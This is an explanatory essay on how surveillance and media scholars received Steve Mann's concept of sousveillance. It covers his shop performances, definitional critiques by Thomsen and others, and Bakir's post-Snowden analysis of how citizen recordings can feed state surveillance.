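# How surveillance and media scholars received and criticized Steve Mann's idea of sousveillance

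## What did Mann mean by sousveillance, and what did his experiments show?

Sousveillance, a word the Canadian engineer Steve Mann introduced in 2001, means watching from below, and in particular ordinary people recording those in authority, such as a shopper photographing a security guard or a passer-by filming an arrest. Its counterpart, surveillance, is the sustained watching or recording of people, typically by an organization with power over them. Surveillance and media scholars adopted Mann's word, and they have argued since about whether it names anything distinct and whether such recording does what Mann hoped.

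Mann took his doctorate at MIT in 1997 and teaches computer engineering in Toronto. According to his University of Toronto profile, an IEEE conference in 2000 recognized him as "the father of wearable computing". His EyeTap, worn like eyeglasses, makes the eye itself work as both a camera and a display. He wore similar equipment through much of his daily life from the mid-1980s, and the trouble it caused him led to the idea of sousveillance. Mann (2004) recalled in *Sousveillance* that individuals had largely stopped minding the equipment by the 1990s, while the guards and officials of large organizations objected more and more. Guards at the Art Gallery of Ontario pushed him out of the building, and the chief curator later cited possible copyright infringement. He came to believe that the places most hostile to his camera had the most cameras of their own.

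### The word and the panopticon

Mann formed the word by replacing *sur* (above) in the French *surveiller*, to watch from above, with *sous* (below). The earliest citation in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, is his 2001 announcement of a book introducing "the notion of sousveillance (inverse surveillance)". That November the *Ottawa Citizen* printed his explanation, which the radio program A Way with Words reproduces on its website. He gave the example of a taxi with a camera that photographs the passenger. If the passenger photographs the driver, that is sousveillance. The Oxford English Dictionary, which also dates the word to 2001, added it in June 2021, and the MIT Media Lab (2021) credited Mann, its former student, when it announced the addition.

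Two years after the word appeared, Mann published the first full scholarly statement of the idea, *Sousveillance* (2003), with Jason Nolan, of the University of Toronto's Knowledge Media Design Institute, and the sociologist Barry Wellman. The paper described an "inverse panopticon", in which individuals take over the technology of control and use it to observe those in authority. Its best-known example was George Holliday's video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King.

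The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison, which he also recommended for schools, hospitals and workplaces. A guard in a tower can see every inmate, but the inmates cannot see the guard or know whether anyone is in the tower, so they have reason to behave all the time. The French philosopher Michel Foucault made this a general model of modern power, in which people go on disciplining themselves even when the watching is intermittent or stops altogether.

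In 2003 the panopticon was the dominant model in the study of surveillance. *Surveillance & Society*, which published the sousveillance paper, was a year old. *Seeing Surveillance* (Fussey 2022) traced the journal to a workshop at the University of Hull in 2000. Its editors had called for papers on "Foucault and Panopticism" for the issue that carried the sousveillance paper (*News January 2003*). In the same issue, *Panoptic Power and the Pathologisation of Vision* (Yar 2003) called the panopticon "a kind of leitmotif in surveillance studies" and reviewed other scholars' doubts about it. Some had pointed out that street cameras cannot follow one person continuously, often cannot identify anyone, and do not impose the drills and timetables of a prison. Others thought that control now worked more through coded data than through watching bodies. Still others kept the model but stretched it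 to cover databases.

Mann and colleagues did not take up these objections. They treated shops and streets with cameras as "neo-panopticons" and asked what would happen if someone inside one looked back at the watchers. This tied sousveillance to the panopticon, a metaphor that surveillance scholars were beginning to tire of. Fussey recalled that by 2006 the sociologist Kevin Haggerty had had "enough" of it.

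### Reflectionism

Mann worked out the reasoning behind sousveillance before he had the word for it. In *"Reflectionism" and "Diffusionism"* (1998), he objected in particular to department stores that film their customers but forbid them to take photographs. He listed the ways staff defend the cameras: they appeal to the customer's own safety, say that a manager or an insurance company requires the cameras, or ask why the customer is so paranoid.

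Mann's method, reflectionism, borrows the tactic of *détournement* from the Situationists, a radical art movement. Artists using this tactic take over the tools of the powerful and place them in a setting where they look strange. Mann also turned the tools on their owners, to show them their own conduct as if in a mirror. In a piece he called *ShootingBack*, he asked store staff why their cameras were pointing at him, while a camera in his sunglasses recorded their replies. They typically said that only criminals fear cameras. Mann then pulled an ordinary video camera out of his satchel and pointed it at them.

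Another piece, *Probably Camera*, recreated the uncertainty of the panopticon with two dice and a dark plastic dome mounted on a backpack. A helper rolled the dice out of the wearer's sight, then put a light bulb in the dome if the total was two or three and a camera if it was higher. The chance of a camera was 33 in 36, or about 92 percent, and the wearer could truthfully tell a guard that he was not certain what the dome contained.

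The 2003 paper contrasted reflectionism with privacy regulation, the more usual remedy. The American Civil Liberties Union had proposed binding rules on when cameras may run, how long operators may store the images and with whom they may share them. Mann and colleagues thought such regulation "as much pacifier as solution", because outside bodies would still hold and exchange the recordings, and individuals would still have little power over those bodies. They wanted to make the two sides more equal by letting the people being watched record the watchers. Their complaint about regulation has some merit, but it also applies to reflectionism, since a customer who films a store does not change what is in the store's archive. A rule that makes the store erase its footage after a week does reduce what it holds.

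### The five performances

In 2001 Mann and his students tried the method in the streets, restaurants, malls and stores of a major shopping district in a large English-Canadian city. The approach came from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who deliberately broke everyday norms to expose them. Mann and colleagues said they aimed less to understand surveillance than to start a dialogue with front-line staff and gauge how hard those staff would try to suppress photography.

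The first performance broke no rules. On busy evenings the wearer walked downtown with a projector powered by a 120-volt battery in a backpack. It cast an image onto the ground, right side up for the people facing it. They saw live video of themselves with the caption "www.existech.com". Because of the ".com", many took the wearer for a salesman and asked what was on sale. Shoppers and young people lining up for dance clubs liked product displays and disliked artistic or satirical ones. People rarely objected to appearing in an advertisement.

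For Performance Two, Mann kept the projector but hid the camera, an infrared night-vision model. People could see their own images on the pavement but not the camera, and they often went looking for it, captivated and sometimes amused. Some displays mixed the video with slogans such as "ADVERTISING IS THEFT of personal solitude". People were much less playful when the wearer went into malls and stores. The wearer met more objections in places where customers were more heavily watched, whether the projection was satire or advertising.

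Performance Three made the photography obvious. The wearer added a head-mounted consumer camera, a Kodak DC 260, which flashed and gave a loud artificial click every 19 seconds. Each new photograph appeared on the ground next to the live video, with text such as "CAMERAS REDUCE CRIME". Staff often objected, and the wearers gave excuses. The apparatus had no buttons, so the wearer could claim to have no control over it, and it kept taking pictures while the wearer explained this. Sometimes it was screwed to a frame around the wearer's skull, or the performers used a camera they had modified to "malfunction" and stay on. Wearers also cited a contract or their livelihood as reasons for taking the pictures. In one version, the wearer had a headset and reported loudly to a remote "boss" that people seemed to be objecting to the pictures. Mann and colleagues wrote that the objections then vanished,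 and they compared the effect to Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority.

In the fourth performance, performers showed shop staff hidden-camera recordings on flat screens. To make such recordings, performers had earlier gone into shops and asked what the dark domes on the ceiling were. One record-store owner said they were light fixtures, and staff in another shop said they were temperature sensors. Performers could also wear domes of the same type without knowing what was inside. Mann and colleagues reported that when the wearer and an employee could each cite a policy requiring them to photograph the other, the two could chat about sports and the weather while doing it.

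In Performance Five, the performers presented the domes as fashion, with a high-quality corporate brochure, so that a clerk who objected would be objecting to a consumer product. Once, a series of people entered an establishment wearing larger and larger domes until someone complained. Another time, a performer wore a screen on their back that showed the view from a camera on their front, and explained that this was an "invisibility suit". Performers sometimes offered to cover the screens with paper when staff disliked them. This offer separated two complaints that people tend to confuse, one about a camera collecting their image (privacy) and one about a display intruding on them (solitude).

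### What the guards tolerated

The main finding concerns the wearer's excuse. Mann and colleagues arranged the excuses on a scale from "will not" through "may not" to "cannot":

| The wearer's position | Typical response from staff |
|---|---|
| Will not stop: refuses to | The situation escalates |
| May not stop: a contract or employer requires the pictures | The situation stays neutral |
| Cannot stop: the device is out of the wearer's control or fixed to the head | Staff usually accept it |

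Mann and his co-authors had expected guards to object more to the challenge to their authority than to the recording itself, and this pattern fits that expectation. It also fits the idea of the mirror, because wearers who blamed a distant boss were giving staff the same excuse the stores used. Some managers posed as clerks and told the performers to get the manager's permission. Other managers cited head office, and head offices cited their insurers.

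This result is awkward for anyone who hopes that sousveillance will empower people. Staff tolerated the camera when the wearer disclaimed responsibility for it, and they reacted worst when the wearer openly insisted on filming, as a citizen asserting a right would.

The evidence for this finding is limited. Mann and colleagues wrote that hundreds of people took part in or directly observed each performance, but most of those must have been bystanders, and the scale concerns guards and clerks. They did not report how many staff heard each excuse, how many objected or how many shops the performers visited. They wrote that "the majority" of surveillance personnel did not object to a wearer without control, but gave no total. The experiments also had no comparison group. A guard would probably escalate matters if a customer refused to turn off a loud radio, too, in which case the first row of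 the table is about refusal and has little to do with cameras. Staff who met a person with a machine screwed to a skull frame may have been embarrassed or kind rather than deferential.

The link between surveillance and hostility is even weaker. Mann and colleagues found the strongest objections in casinos, jewelry stores and the more heavily monitored department stores. But a jeweler who fears robbery may both install cameras and dislike strangers photographing the display cases, so surveillance and hostility could occur together without either causing the other. The observations also came from the performers themselves. One of them, Jennifer Marchand, described employees huddling and guards rushing over out of concern for the performers' safety, and found the experience "hard. But exhilarating".

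The performances also took place in only one city. In a footnote, Mann and his coauthors suggested that deference to authority might set Canadians apart from Americans, and that it would be interesting to repeat the performances in other cultures.

The paper is also inconsistent about its results. It predicted that staff would drop their objections in Performance Five, where the recording looked like one corporation monitoring another, but its conclusions place the "only instances of acceptance" in Performance Four. The conclusions also contradict the paper's account of Performance Three, in which most staff accepted a wearer who could not control the camera. Because the paper gives no counts, readers cannot tell which statement is right.

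Mann's later results were closer to what was expected. In 2004 he reported that owners of jewelry stores and pawnshops did not object to camera jewelry even when he told them bluntly that it contained a camera, and that many of the jewelers wanted to sell it. He again gave no numbers, and he presented the paper as a personal narrative without the objectivity usual in a scholarly article. The performances make it believable that people's reactions to the same camera depend on how the wearer presents it, but they don't show how often this happens or how far the pattern holds outside those shops.

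### Two kinds of sousveillance, and two related terms

The shop performances aimed cameras at people with authority over the wearer. Much of Mann's own daily recording had no such target, so in 2004 he distinguished two kinds of sousveillance. Hierarchical sousveillance is the recording of authorities or surveillance systems for a political or legal purpose, as when a citizen photographs a police officer to document an arrest. Personal sousveillance is the recording of an activity by someone taking part in it, not necessarily for a political purpose, as when a parent's glasses capture a baby's first steps. Mann added that people often swap roles, since the driver of a cab one day may be a passenger in someone else's the next.

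Coveillance means people of equal standing watching one another, such as two neighbors who each notice when the other comes home. Equiveillance is a balance between surveillance and sousveillance. A shop would come near it if customers could film the staff as freely as the shop's cameras film customers. But Mann and colleagues had already warned in 2003 that universal watching might only serve those in power.

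The 2003 paper treated coveillance as separate from both surveillance and sousveillance. A year later, Mann listed it in his glossary as an aspect of sousveillance, which he defined in two ways: the recording of an activity by a participant, and the recording of a high-ranking official by someone of lower authority. The parent's video meets only the first definition.

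## Is sousveillance really different from surveillance?

Mann's two 2004 definitions of sousveillance cover different things, so anyone who wants to keep the word has to say how it differs from surveillance. Frej Klem Thomsen, then a senior researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, argued in *The concepts of surveillance and sousveillance* (*Social Science Information*, 2019) that nobody has done this and that scholars should "simply stop using" the word. In his view, jargon makes a text harder to read, so it is justified only if it makes the text shorter or more precise.

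### Thomsen's definition of surveillance

Thomsen starts with surveillance itself. On his account, someone puts a person under surveillance when four conditions hold:

1. The watcher makes one or more observations of the person.
2. The observation is extensive enough, or the watcher means it to be.
3. The watcher intends to obtain some information about the person.
4. The method is suitable for obtaining that information.

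Under this definition, observation includes listening, tracking a phone and mining someone's online activity. A glance at a fellow passenger's scarf is too brief to count as surveillance, though noting her clothes on the train every day might be enough. Casting her horoscope does not meet the fourth condition. The watcher can be anyone or anything, including a police force, an algorithm, or a woman checking her own heart rate on a wristband. Mann and colleagues had a much narrower idea of surveillance in 2003, when they described it as "organizations observing people".

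To define sousveillance, Thomsen adds a fifth condition to these four and tries out six candidates for it. He assumes that nothing can be both surveillance and sousveillance, because scholars who use the words treat them as alternatives. He seems to be right about how scholars use them. Van der Laarse and Neuman, who study what they call inverse surveillance, keep the two terms separate because they see that as the academic consensus. They add, however, that surveillance could serve as an umbrella term.

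The assumption settles the question before any example comes up. Anything that meets the five conditions for sousveillance also meets the first four, which are Thomsen's own definition of surveillance. Any definition that adds a condition to those four would likewise make sousveillance a kind of surveillance. His examples matter only if "surveillance" also has a narrower everyday meaning that excludes sousveillance, and for that he relies on his readers' intuitions.

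### The spy, the paparazzo and the farmer

The first proposed difference is that in sousveillance the watcher has less power than the person watched. Thomsen offers three cases against it. A lone Swedish intelligence agent shadows a group of KGB agents in Cold War Moscow. A poor, isolated immigrant stakes out a Hollywood celebrity on holiday, hoping to sell photographs to the tabloids. The owner of a small farm puts up cameras in case a huge farming conglomerate that wants to buy him out sends people to sabotage his equipment. All three look like ordinary surveillance, yet in at least one, and probably more, the watcher is far weaker than the target.

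If sousveillance is a kind of surveillance, these cases no longer work as objections, because the Swedish agent is conducting surveillance from below. They still show that defining sousveillance by power alone groups very different people together, such as the tabloid photographer and the passer-by who films an arrest. Mann's hierarchical sousveillance partly solves this problem, since it requires a political or legal purpose and the photographer only wants money. Thomsen does not test purpose as a criterion.

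Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, traced the meaning of "surveillance" from "close observation, especially of a suspected spy or criminal" to its recent use for a whole economic order. The old sense applied whether or not the watcher was the stronger party, but Mann was objecting to stores that film everyone who comes in.

Thomsen's complaint that "power" is vague does not depend on the either/or assumption, and it is harder to answer. Power could mean wealth, strength, social status, the legal ability to harm someone without reprisal, psychological dominance or better information, and different cases count as sousveillance under each meaning. A rich customer who films a badly paid guard has more wealth and status than the guard, but the guard can throw the customer out. Mann's own examples have the same problem, because it is unclear whether a cab driver has more power than the passenger who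 photographs him.

Thomsen adds that there must be some minimum difference in power, but he can't see where to set it. This part of his complaint is weaker, because he accepts that "extensive enough" has no definite threshold either and says such vagueness is not inherently a problem.

### The other five conditions

Some of the remaining counterexamples hold up whether or not sousveillance is a kind of surveillance. One proposal Thomsen takes from Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's work on a "generalized sousveillance society" is that sousveillance is open and surveillance is secret. But cities often advertise their street cameras. Even if sousveillance is a kind of surveillance, the proposal would wrongly count these cameras as instruments of sousveillance, when they are the kind Mann was protesting against.

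Another proposed difference is that sousveillance makes its recordings public. Thomsen objects that surveillance can do this too, since a paparazzo takes pictures in order to publish them. This objection fails if a practice can be both surveillance and sousveillance. Even then, requiring publication would wrongly exclude from sousveillance a witness who gives her video of an arrest only to a lawyer.

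Thomsen has three objections to reciprocity, the condition that the person watched must also watch the watcher. First, reciprocity may amount to no more than transparency. Second, it would turn the Swedish agent into a sousveiller as soon as the KGB began watching him back. Third, it leaves out a bystander who discreetly films police officers violently arresting an innocent person, although this is as clear an example of sousveillance as its supporters could offer. The third objection is decisive because a condition for sousveillance should not exclude such a clear case.

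Another possible distinction is that private individuals carry out sousveillance and institutions carry out surveillance. (Thomsen's draft states this condition backwards, but his discussion makes the meaning clear.) His counterexample is a stalker who follows and photographs her victim and listens through the victim's windows with a laser microphone. If the categories may overlap, the stalker is a private person conducting surveillance, and Thomsen's objection fails as he states it. Still, nobody who admires sousveillance wants to include the stalker. The line between private and institutional watchers is also unclear. Thomsen asks whether a corner shop with a camera is an institution and, if not, whether a chain of such shops is.

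The last proposed difference is that sousveillance is morally good. Thomsen imagines motorists who photograph mobile speed cameras and post the locations online so that other drivers can speed without being caught. This looks like sousveillance, and it does harm. Police surveillance of organized crime, on the other hand, can prevent murders. Both examples are convincing. Also, if sousveillance were good by definition, we could not ask whether a given act of it was justified.

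The motorists also pose a problem for Thomsen's argument. They photograph a machine, not a person, and only as they drive past, so by his own definition they are not conducting surveillance of anybody. The same may be true of a shopper who takes one picture of a guard, since a single picture is hardly extensive. Thomsen suggests that scholars could replace "sousveillance" with "citizens performing surveillance against corporations", but that phrase would not cover some of the acts Mann coined his word for.

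He also does not consider Mann's 2004 definition of sousveillance as recording by a participant in the activity, since the only work by Mann in his bibliography is the 2003 paper. He quotes Ganascia's remark that the people recording usually take part in the event, but draws from it only the test of openness. Requiring participation would exclude the spy, the paparazzo and the stalker, who take no part in what they record, but it would also exclude the bystander at the arrest and include the arresting officer's body camera.

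### Authority instead of power

Mann and Mir Adnan Ali offered firmer definitions in 2013, which the legal philosopher John Danaher examined in a two-part 2014 essay on the website of the IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology. Ali and Mann define surveillance as monitoring by someone in a position of authority over the subject, and sousveillance as monitoring by someone without that authority. In both cases the monitoring must be recorded or transmitted. They define authority as having both the ability and the legitimacy to impose one's will on another person. Danaher would drop the legitimacy requirement, since the worst surveillance often comes from people who have no right to impose their will.

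Even without legitimacy, authority is easier to identify than power. A guard can order a shopper to leave, whereas a celebrity usually can't order a photographer off a public street. But Ali and Mann require only that the watcher lack authority, so their definition of sousveillance includes the stalker, the paparazzo and two neighbors watching each other. A stricter rule, that the person recorded must have authority over the person recording, would exclude all three but keep the shopper and the guard, as well as the Swedish agent, whom the KGB could arrest.

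Most of Danaher's essay is about whether sousveillance would do any good. Ali and Mann argue mainly on economic grounds that people avoid useful deals because they fear being cheated, and that a recording of what each side promised would make cheating riskier. Recordings would also help when one side knows more than the other. The owner of a used car could prove that he had looked after it, and someone buying insurance could show how carefully she lived. The argument from justice is that citizens with full records of their own conduct could challenge the decisions of impersonal bureaucracies.

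Danaher pointed out that some people might refuse to deal with anyone who insisted on recording them. Ali and Mann answer that people will get used to being recorded as the practice spreads. But they also say the practice will spread because it is economically beneficial, and it won't be if too many people refuse. Danaher also noted that a citizen with perfect records may still face bureaucratic rules that are vague or leave officials a lot of discretion.

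His objection about insurance bears on how sousveillance is defined. A customer who records her life to get a lower premium does so freely, but once the insurer demands such recordings from everyone, it becomes an authority monitoring its customers. Sousveillance has then turned into surveillance, even though the customer still wears the same camera and records the same footage. The distinction depends on who can require the recording, which nobody can tell from the footage.

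### Individuals, organizations and counter-surveillance

Thomsen tried to distinguish the two terms, but Shiv Ganesh, a communication scholar then at Massey University in New Zealand, doubted in *Managing Surveillance* (2016) that the practices themselves can be separated. For much of the twentieth century, recording and transmitting were expensive, so surveillance was something organizations did to individuals. Cheap digital media now let individuals watch organizations and each other. Ganesh calls this "surveillant individualism", meaning the pivotal role that individuals now play both in surveillance and in resisting it. It includes sousveillance, coveillance, and people's habit of producing and consuming surveillance at the same time, as users of social networks do.

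Ganesh argues that what counts as resistance depends on how one theorizes surveillance. In structural theories, which draw mostly on the sociologist Max Weber and on George Orwell, an identifiable organization watches subordinates in order to control them. A typical example is a factory manager timing a worker's every movement. Resistance then means interfering with the watcher. The sociologist Gary Marx listed ways to do this, including avoiding the cameras, feeding them false data, breaking them, and observing the observers, the category that includes sousveillance.

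In poststructural theories, which draw on Foucault and Gilles Deleuze, watching comes from many directions rather than from a single watcher at the top, and it shapes how people understand and conduct themselves. On this view, it makes little sense to speak of resisting surveillance from outside, and someone who films a guard joins an endless cycle of observation. Ganesh did not choose between the theories, but he noted that poststructural writers keep naming the police and the FBI as the watchers.

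An example from Ganesh's earlier research shows why the labels are hard to apply. Activists in Wellington communicated through the alternative news site Indymedia. Police read the site to monitor them, and so did local neo-Nazis. Some of the activists then began tracking who was visiting the site and from where. The police were conducting surveillance and the activists who tracked them sousveillance, but the neo-Nazis had no authority over anyone and were not really watching from below. Coveillance fits them best, though the word makes them sound harmless.

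Ganesh also found the border between sousveillance and counter-surveillance unclear. He quotes Torin Monahan's 2006 definition of counter-surveillance as "intentional, tactical uses, or disruptions of surveillance technologies to challenge institutional power asymmetries". Monahan's examples include destroying cameras, publishing maps of routes with few cameras, filming the staff who run the cameras, and staging plays about surveillance in public. Roger Clarke, on his website, treats sousveillance as one form of counter-surveillance, while Ganesh proposed treating counter-surveillance as one aspect of sousveillance. Neither category fully contains the other. A protester who smashes a camera challenges surveillance without recording anyone, and a parent whose glasses film a baby's first steps isn't challenging anything. The two overlap when somebody films the guards as a protest, as Mann did.

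Monahan's main criticism was that activists tend to treat surveillance as a problem for individuals and resist it individually, which leaves the institutions, policies and cultural assumptions behind it mostly unchallenged. Mann's performances fit this description well, since they addressed front-line staff rather than head offices.

Ganesh similarly argued that people often do not resist digital surveillance collectively. In his examples, students in Maryland copied their enemies' license plates and drove past a speed camera to get them fined, and motorists in many countries flash their headlights to warn of speed cameras. These anecdotes don't establish how common individual resistance is, and Ganesh also mentioned the hacker group Anonymous, which does act collectively. His examples better support his warning that individual watching can be reactionary or even authoritarian, since they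 include citizens reporting other drivers for speeding. A person who films a neighbor and sends the video to the police helps an authority watch more people.

### Mann's own classifications

Mann's relevant texts are older than Thomsen's paper, but they contain answers to it. In a 2013 passage, which *Sousveillance as a Response to Surveillance* reproduces, he made "veillance" the general word for watching, with surveillance and sousveillance as two kinds of it. Thomsen's broad sense of surveillance is close to what Mann calls veillance, so they disagree partly about which word should be the general one. Mann still has to explain how the two kinds differ.

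In *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)* (2016), Mann sorted watching partly by where the camera is. Surveillance generally uses cameras fixed to stationary objects. Cameras that people wear or carry, and cameras on drones, belong to "kineveillance", or watching from a moving position. The idea goes back to 2004, when Mann described personal sousveillance as bringing cameras down from lamp posts and ceilings to eye level. This test is less vague than one based on "power", because anyone can check whether a camera is on a wall or on a person's head. But a camera's position does not show whether its user has authority. The farmer's cameras are fixed, the stalker carries hers, and a police drone moves even though it watches from above both physically and in authority.

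Mann's shortest definition in the 2016 paper is that surveillance happens "when we're being watched" and sousveillance "when we do the watching". The distinction depends on who "we" are. If a shopper films a guard, the guard is also being watched and could just as fairly call the filming surveillance.

Elsewhere, the paper uses "surveillance" to mean a machine's sensing of its user and "sousveillance" to mean the user's ability to see what the machine is doing. Mann's example is a light switch he built to be frustrating. It responds after a random delay of three to five seconds and ignores about one press in ten, so people press again and turn the light back off. The example is a good lesson in design, but the switch has no authority over anyone.

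Much of the paper is about instruments that make a sensor's reach visible, including a robot that finds a live microphone hidden in a bookshelf. Mann describes the space around a camera or microphone with a function, ψ, whose magnitude indicates the probability of being observed. The value ⟨ψ|ψ⟩ rises as a person approaches the sensor. He applies the same function to surveillance and sousveillance cameras, so his mathematics treats both the same way. Thomsen asked what distinguishes watching the powerful from being watched by them. Most of the 2016 classification doesn't answer that question, because it separates fixed cameras from moving ones and people from machines.

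Mann's remarks about permission come closer to distinguishing the two. Mann (2012), in *McVeillance*, called the one-sided camera rules of stores a "monopoly on sight". In 2016 he added that the kind of society people live in depends on which forms of watching it permits or prohibits, relative to one another. Anyone can verify this inequality by looking at the cameras on a shop's ceiling and the no-photography sign on its door. But Mann is describing the rules of a place, and he does not specify which acts are sousveillance. Thomsen could make the same complaint in plain words by saying that the shop films its customers but does not let them film back.

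## Does sousveillance feed the surveillance it opposes?

If the shop let its customers film back, it would have more cameras in it, and somebody could collect all the recordings. Mann and colleagues saw this difficulty in their 2003 paper. Near the end, they called sousveillance "an act of liberation" and, one sentence later, called the total watching it makes possible "an ultimate act of acquiescence". They wrote that universal watching might only serve "the existing dominant power structure", because it would spread the means of monitoring and make data collection ubiquitous. They then quoted the novelist William Gibson, who said in the film *Cyberman* that surveillance would be neutralized if everyone watched the watchers, but they did not choose between the two views.

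They also did not explain how a customer's recording of a guard would come to help those in power. They had joked about it in their street projections. In one, they told passers-by that their pictures would go to the "image and face recognition facility" of EXISTech.com, the performers' corporate front. Vian Bakir, a media scholar at Bangor University in Wales, later gave a serious account of how this could happen, though her first writing on sousveillance was more hopeful.

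### Abu Ghraib and the need for anonymity

In *Sousveillance, Emergent Participatory Media and Strategic Political Communication*, Bakir (2010) connected Mann's term with the participatory web. Using the Abu Ghraib prison as her case study, she asked how such media affect official political communication, the planned messages with which governments try to shape opinion. She also published a book on this theme that year. In *Preview*, a short notice of the book, Rothke counted five case studies, most of them connected with the Iraq war, and mentioned its discussion of YouTube, blogs and other social media.

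At Abu Ghraib, American military police photographed themselves taking part in the torture of prisoners and shared the pictures with friends. Someone then leaked them to the press. Bakir (2015), in *Veillant Panoptic Assemblage*, credited the photographs with unraveling the Bush administration's secret program of torture for intelligence. In Mann's terms, personal sousveillance accidentally became hierarchical sousveillance.

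The example fits the term "sousveillance" only loosely. The guards had complete authority over the prisoners, so under Ali and Mann's definition they were conducting surveillance. Their pictures count as sousveillance only because the guards took part in what they photographed, and as watching from below only in relation to superiors whose policies the pictures helped expose. The case does show that a recording can serve a purpose its maker never had. It can also help the authorities, as when a protester's video helps the police identify the people who marched beside her.

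Bakir also argued in her 2010 book that people who record the powerful need anonymity for sousveillance to become established. A soldier or clerk who exposes a superior may lose their job or go to prison. Five years later, she thought state surveillance had compromised that anonymity.

### From a phone to an intelligence agency

The material that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave to journalists in 2013 changed Bakir's mind. It described how American and British agencies collected the communications of people they did not suspect of anything. Bakir argued that Mann's idea could not account for this because it draws only on the panopticon, where inmates know where they are being watched from.

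She therefore added the surveillant assemblage, which Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson had introduced in 2000. In an assemblage, many separate systems each hold records of part of a person's life. A phone company has their calls, a shop has their purchases and a search engine has their searches. Computers combine these records into a "data double", a profile that a marketer or a security agency can act on, so there may be no guard for the person to film.

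Bakir combined the assemblage and the panopticon into what she called the "veillant panoptic assemblage". In her model, companies collect data, as in the assemblage, and the state searches it to discipline people, as in the panopticon. Everyone watches, but very unequally, and people's recordings of themselves and others pass through companies to the state.

If a clerk photographs a document that shows misconduct in her agency and e-mails it to a reporter, the picture crosses a telecommunications network and ends up on her e-mail provider's servers. According to Bakir's account of the leaked files, an intelligence agency could obtain it in either place. Under PRISM, which began in 2007, the NSA took communications from the servers of companies such as Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple, not necessarily with their consent. Under UPSTREAM and a British program called TEMPORA, agencies tapped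 fiber-optic cables. Between 10 and 25 percent of the world's internet traffic entered British territory through such cables.

The agencies could search the material later. The NSA reportedly kept PRISM data for five years and UPSTREAM data for two, while Britain kept the content of communications for three days and metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, for up to thirty. One NSA program, CO-TRAVELER, looked for unknown associates of a target by finding people whose movements crossed the target's. An agency that wanted to identify the clerk might already have a record of her contact with the reporter.

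For the final step, the tracing of leakers, Bakir pointed to the Obama administration's searches of journalists' personal e-mails for the sources of national security leaks. Officials then became reluctant to discuss even unclassified matters with reporters. Not counting Snowden, the administration had indicted seven officials for leaking, compared with three under all previous presidents combined.

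Bakir documents these steps separately but gives no case in which a citizen's video or selfie went through all of them, and reading one reporter's e-mail does not require bulk collection. The agencies reject her description, saying that they search only for specific information. The British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee concluded that they had neither the resources nor the desire to intercept everything. Bakir answered that technical capacity grows and that a government's desires can change, especially after a terrorist attack. Her argument is better evidence of what the agencies could do than of how often they do it. But that possibility may be enough to silence the clerk, because she has to decide whether to send the photograph before she can know whether anyone will look for her.

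Public posts reach the authorities much more directly. *Whose Tweets are Surveilled for the Police* (Borradaile, 2020) used public records requests to obtain the log files of social media monitoring tools, and reconstructed from them how the tools' keyword searches worked. It cites a survey in which 89 percent of agencies had used social media tools to further criminal investigations. But people's posts can apparently feed surveillance without making it much better at finding dangerous people. Monitoring in Jacksonville, Florida, reportedly brought in mostly protected speech and "useless miscellanea". Police in Corvallis, Oregon, arrested someone in 2018 over tweets that threatened a shooting, but they had learned of the tweets from an anonymous tip line.

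### Equiveillance after Snowden

Mann himself hoped that sousveillance would balance surveillance. In *New Media and the power politics of sousveillance in a surveillance-dominated world*, Mann and Ferenbok (2013) argued that sousveillance was reaching a critical mass because every iPhone, iPad and Android device could now record and transmit. They argued that it could therefore check the corruption that a society with only surveillance is prone to. Bakir's chain begins with these same devices.

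Mann and Ferenbok expected a society in equiveillance to protect whistleblowers, encourage public debate, and adopt both participatory projects and innovations. Bakir used these four conditions to test how close the United States and Britain were to equiveillance two years after the leaks.

Technical innovation did well as a way of resisting surveillance. In September 2014 Apple and Google moved toward default encryption on their newest phones that the companies themselves could not undo. That November WhatsApp announced end-to-end encryption, which allows only the recipient to decrypt a message. British oversight reports warned of the internet "going dark". The companies had commercial reasons for this, because trade bodies expected Snowden's revelations to cost the American cloud industry $35 billion over three years. Bakir nevertheless thought their technical measures and lobbying would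 be among the main pressures on governments to change surveillance law.

Participatory projects are harder to judge. Official reviews consulted civil liberties groups as well as telecommunications companies. Bakir and McStay (2015), in *Forced Transparency or Equivellant Transparency, post-Snowden*, also counted citizen summits, and hackathons that taught the public about encryption. But officials can consult people and then ignore them. Three British groups told the Intelligence and Security Committee that they opposed bulk collection in principle, even if it had prevented terrorist acts, and the committee took the opposite view. Two other British reviews accepted more of what such groups said. In her article, Bakir first calls it "less clear" how these projects fared, and her evidence supports that judgment better than her later ranking of them, with technical innovation, as the strongest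 of the four.

She found whistleblower protection much weaker. Snowden had no faith that going to an inspector general or an authorized member of Congress would lead to reform, so he did not take his documents to them. He therefore lacked even the limited protection that official whistleblowers have. The United States charged him under the Espionage Act of 1917, and he was stranded in Russia. A presidential review group recommended more vetting of employees and another official channel for their complaints, neither of which would help someone who goes to the press.

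Public debate was also poor. *The Guardian* and later *The Intercept*, a news site, published many critical stories, but most of the British press complied with a government notice and barely covered the first leaks. Bakir cites research that found mainstream coverage largely followed politicians and neglected human rights and the regulation of surveillance.

After Edward Snowden's leak, a US oversight board found the NSA's collection of telephone metadata illegal and of minimal value, and in June 2015 the USA Freedom Act restricted the bulk collection of Americans' records, though not foreigners'. This is the best evidence in Bakir's article that exposing the watchers can reduce what they collect. But the leak is an unusual example of watching from below, since Snowden could copy the files only because he worked inside the system.

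Bakir doubted that Snowden could have had the same effect alone. Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists Snowden chose, considered avoiding the mainstream press but came to depend on its editors, technical experts and lawyers. The legal fees ran to millions of dollars. *The Guardian* gave *The New York Times* access to the documents to gain First Amendment protection. When *The Guardian*'s London staff had to smash their own hard drives under the supervision of British intelligence, copies were safe in New York, Brazil and Berlin.

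Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay, had funded *The Intercept*, and this money behind the reporting led Bakir and McStay to ask whether sousveillance is most powerful when libertarianism meets private and corporate wealth. One case can't settle their question, because exposing an intelligence agency with stolen files is unusually expensive and legally dangerous. A bystander who films an arrest doesn't need a wealthy backer, although she may still need a broadcaster.

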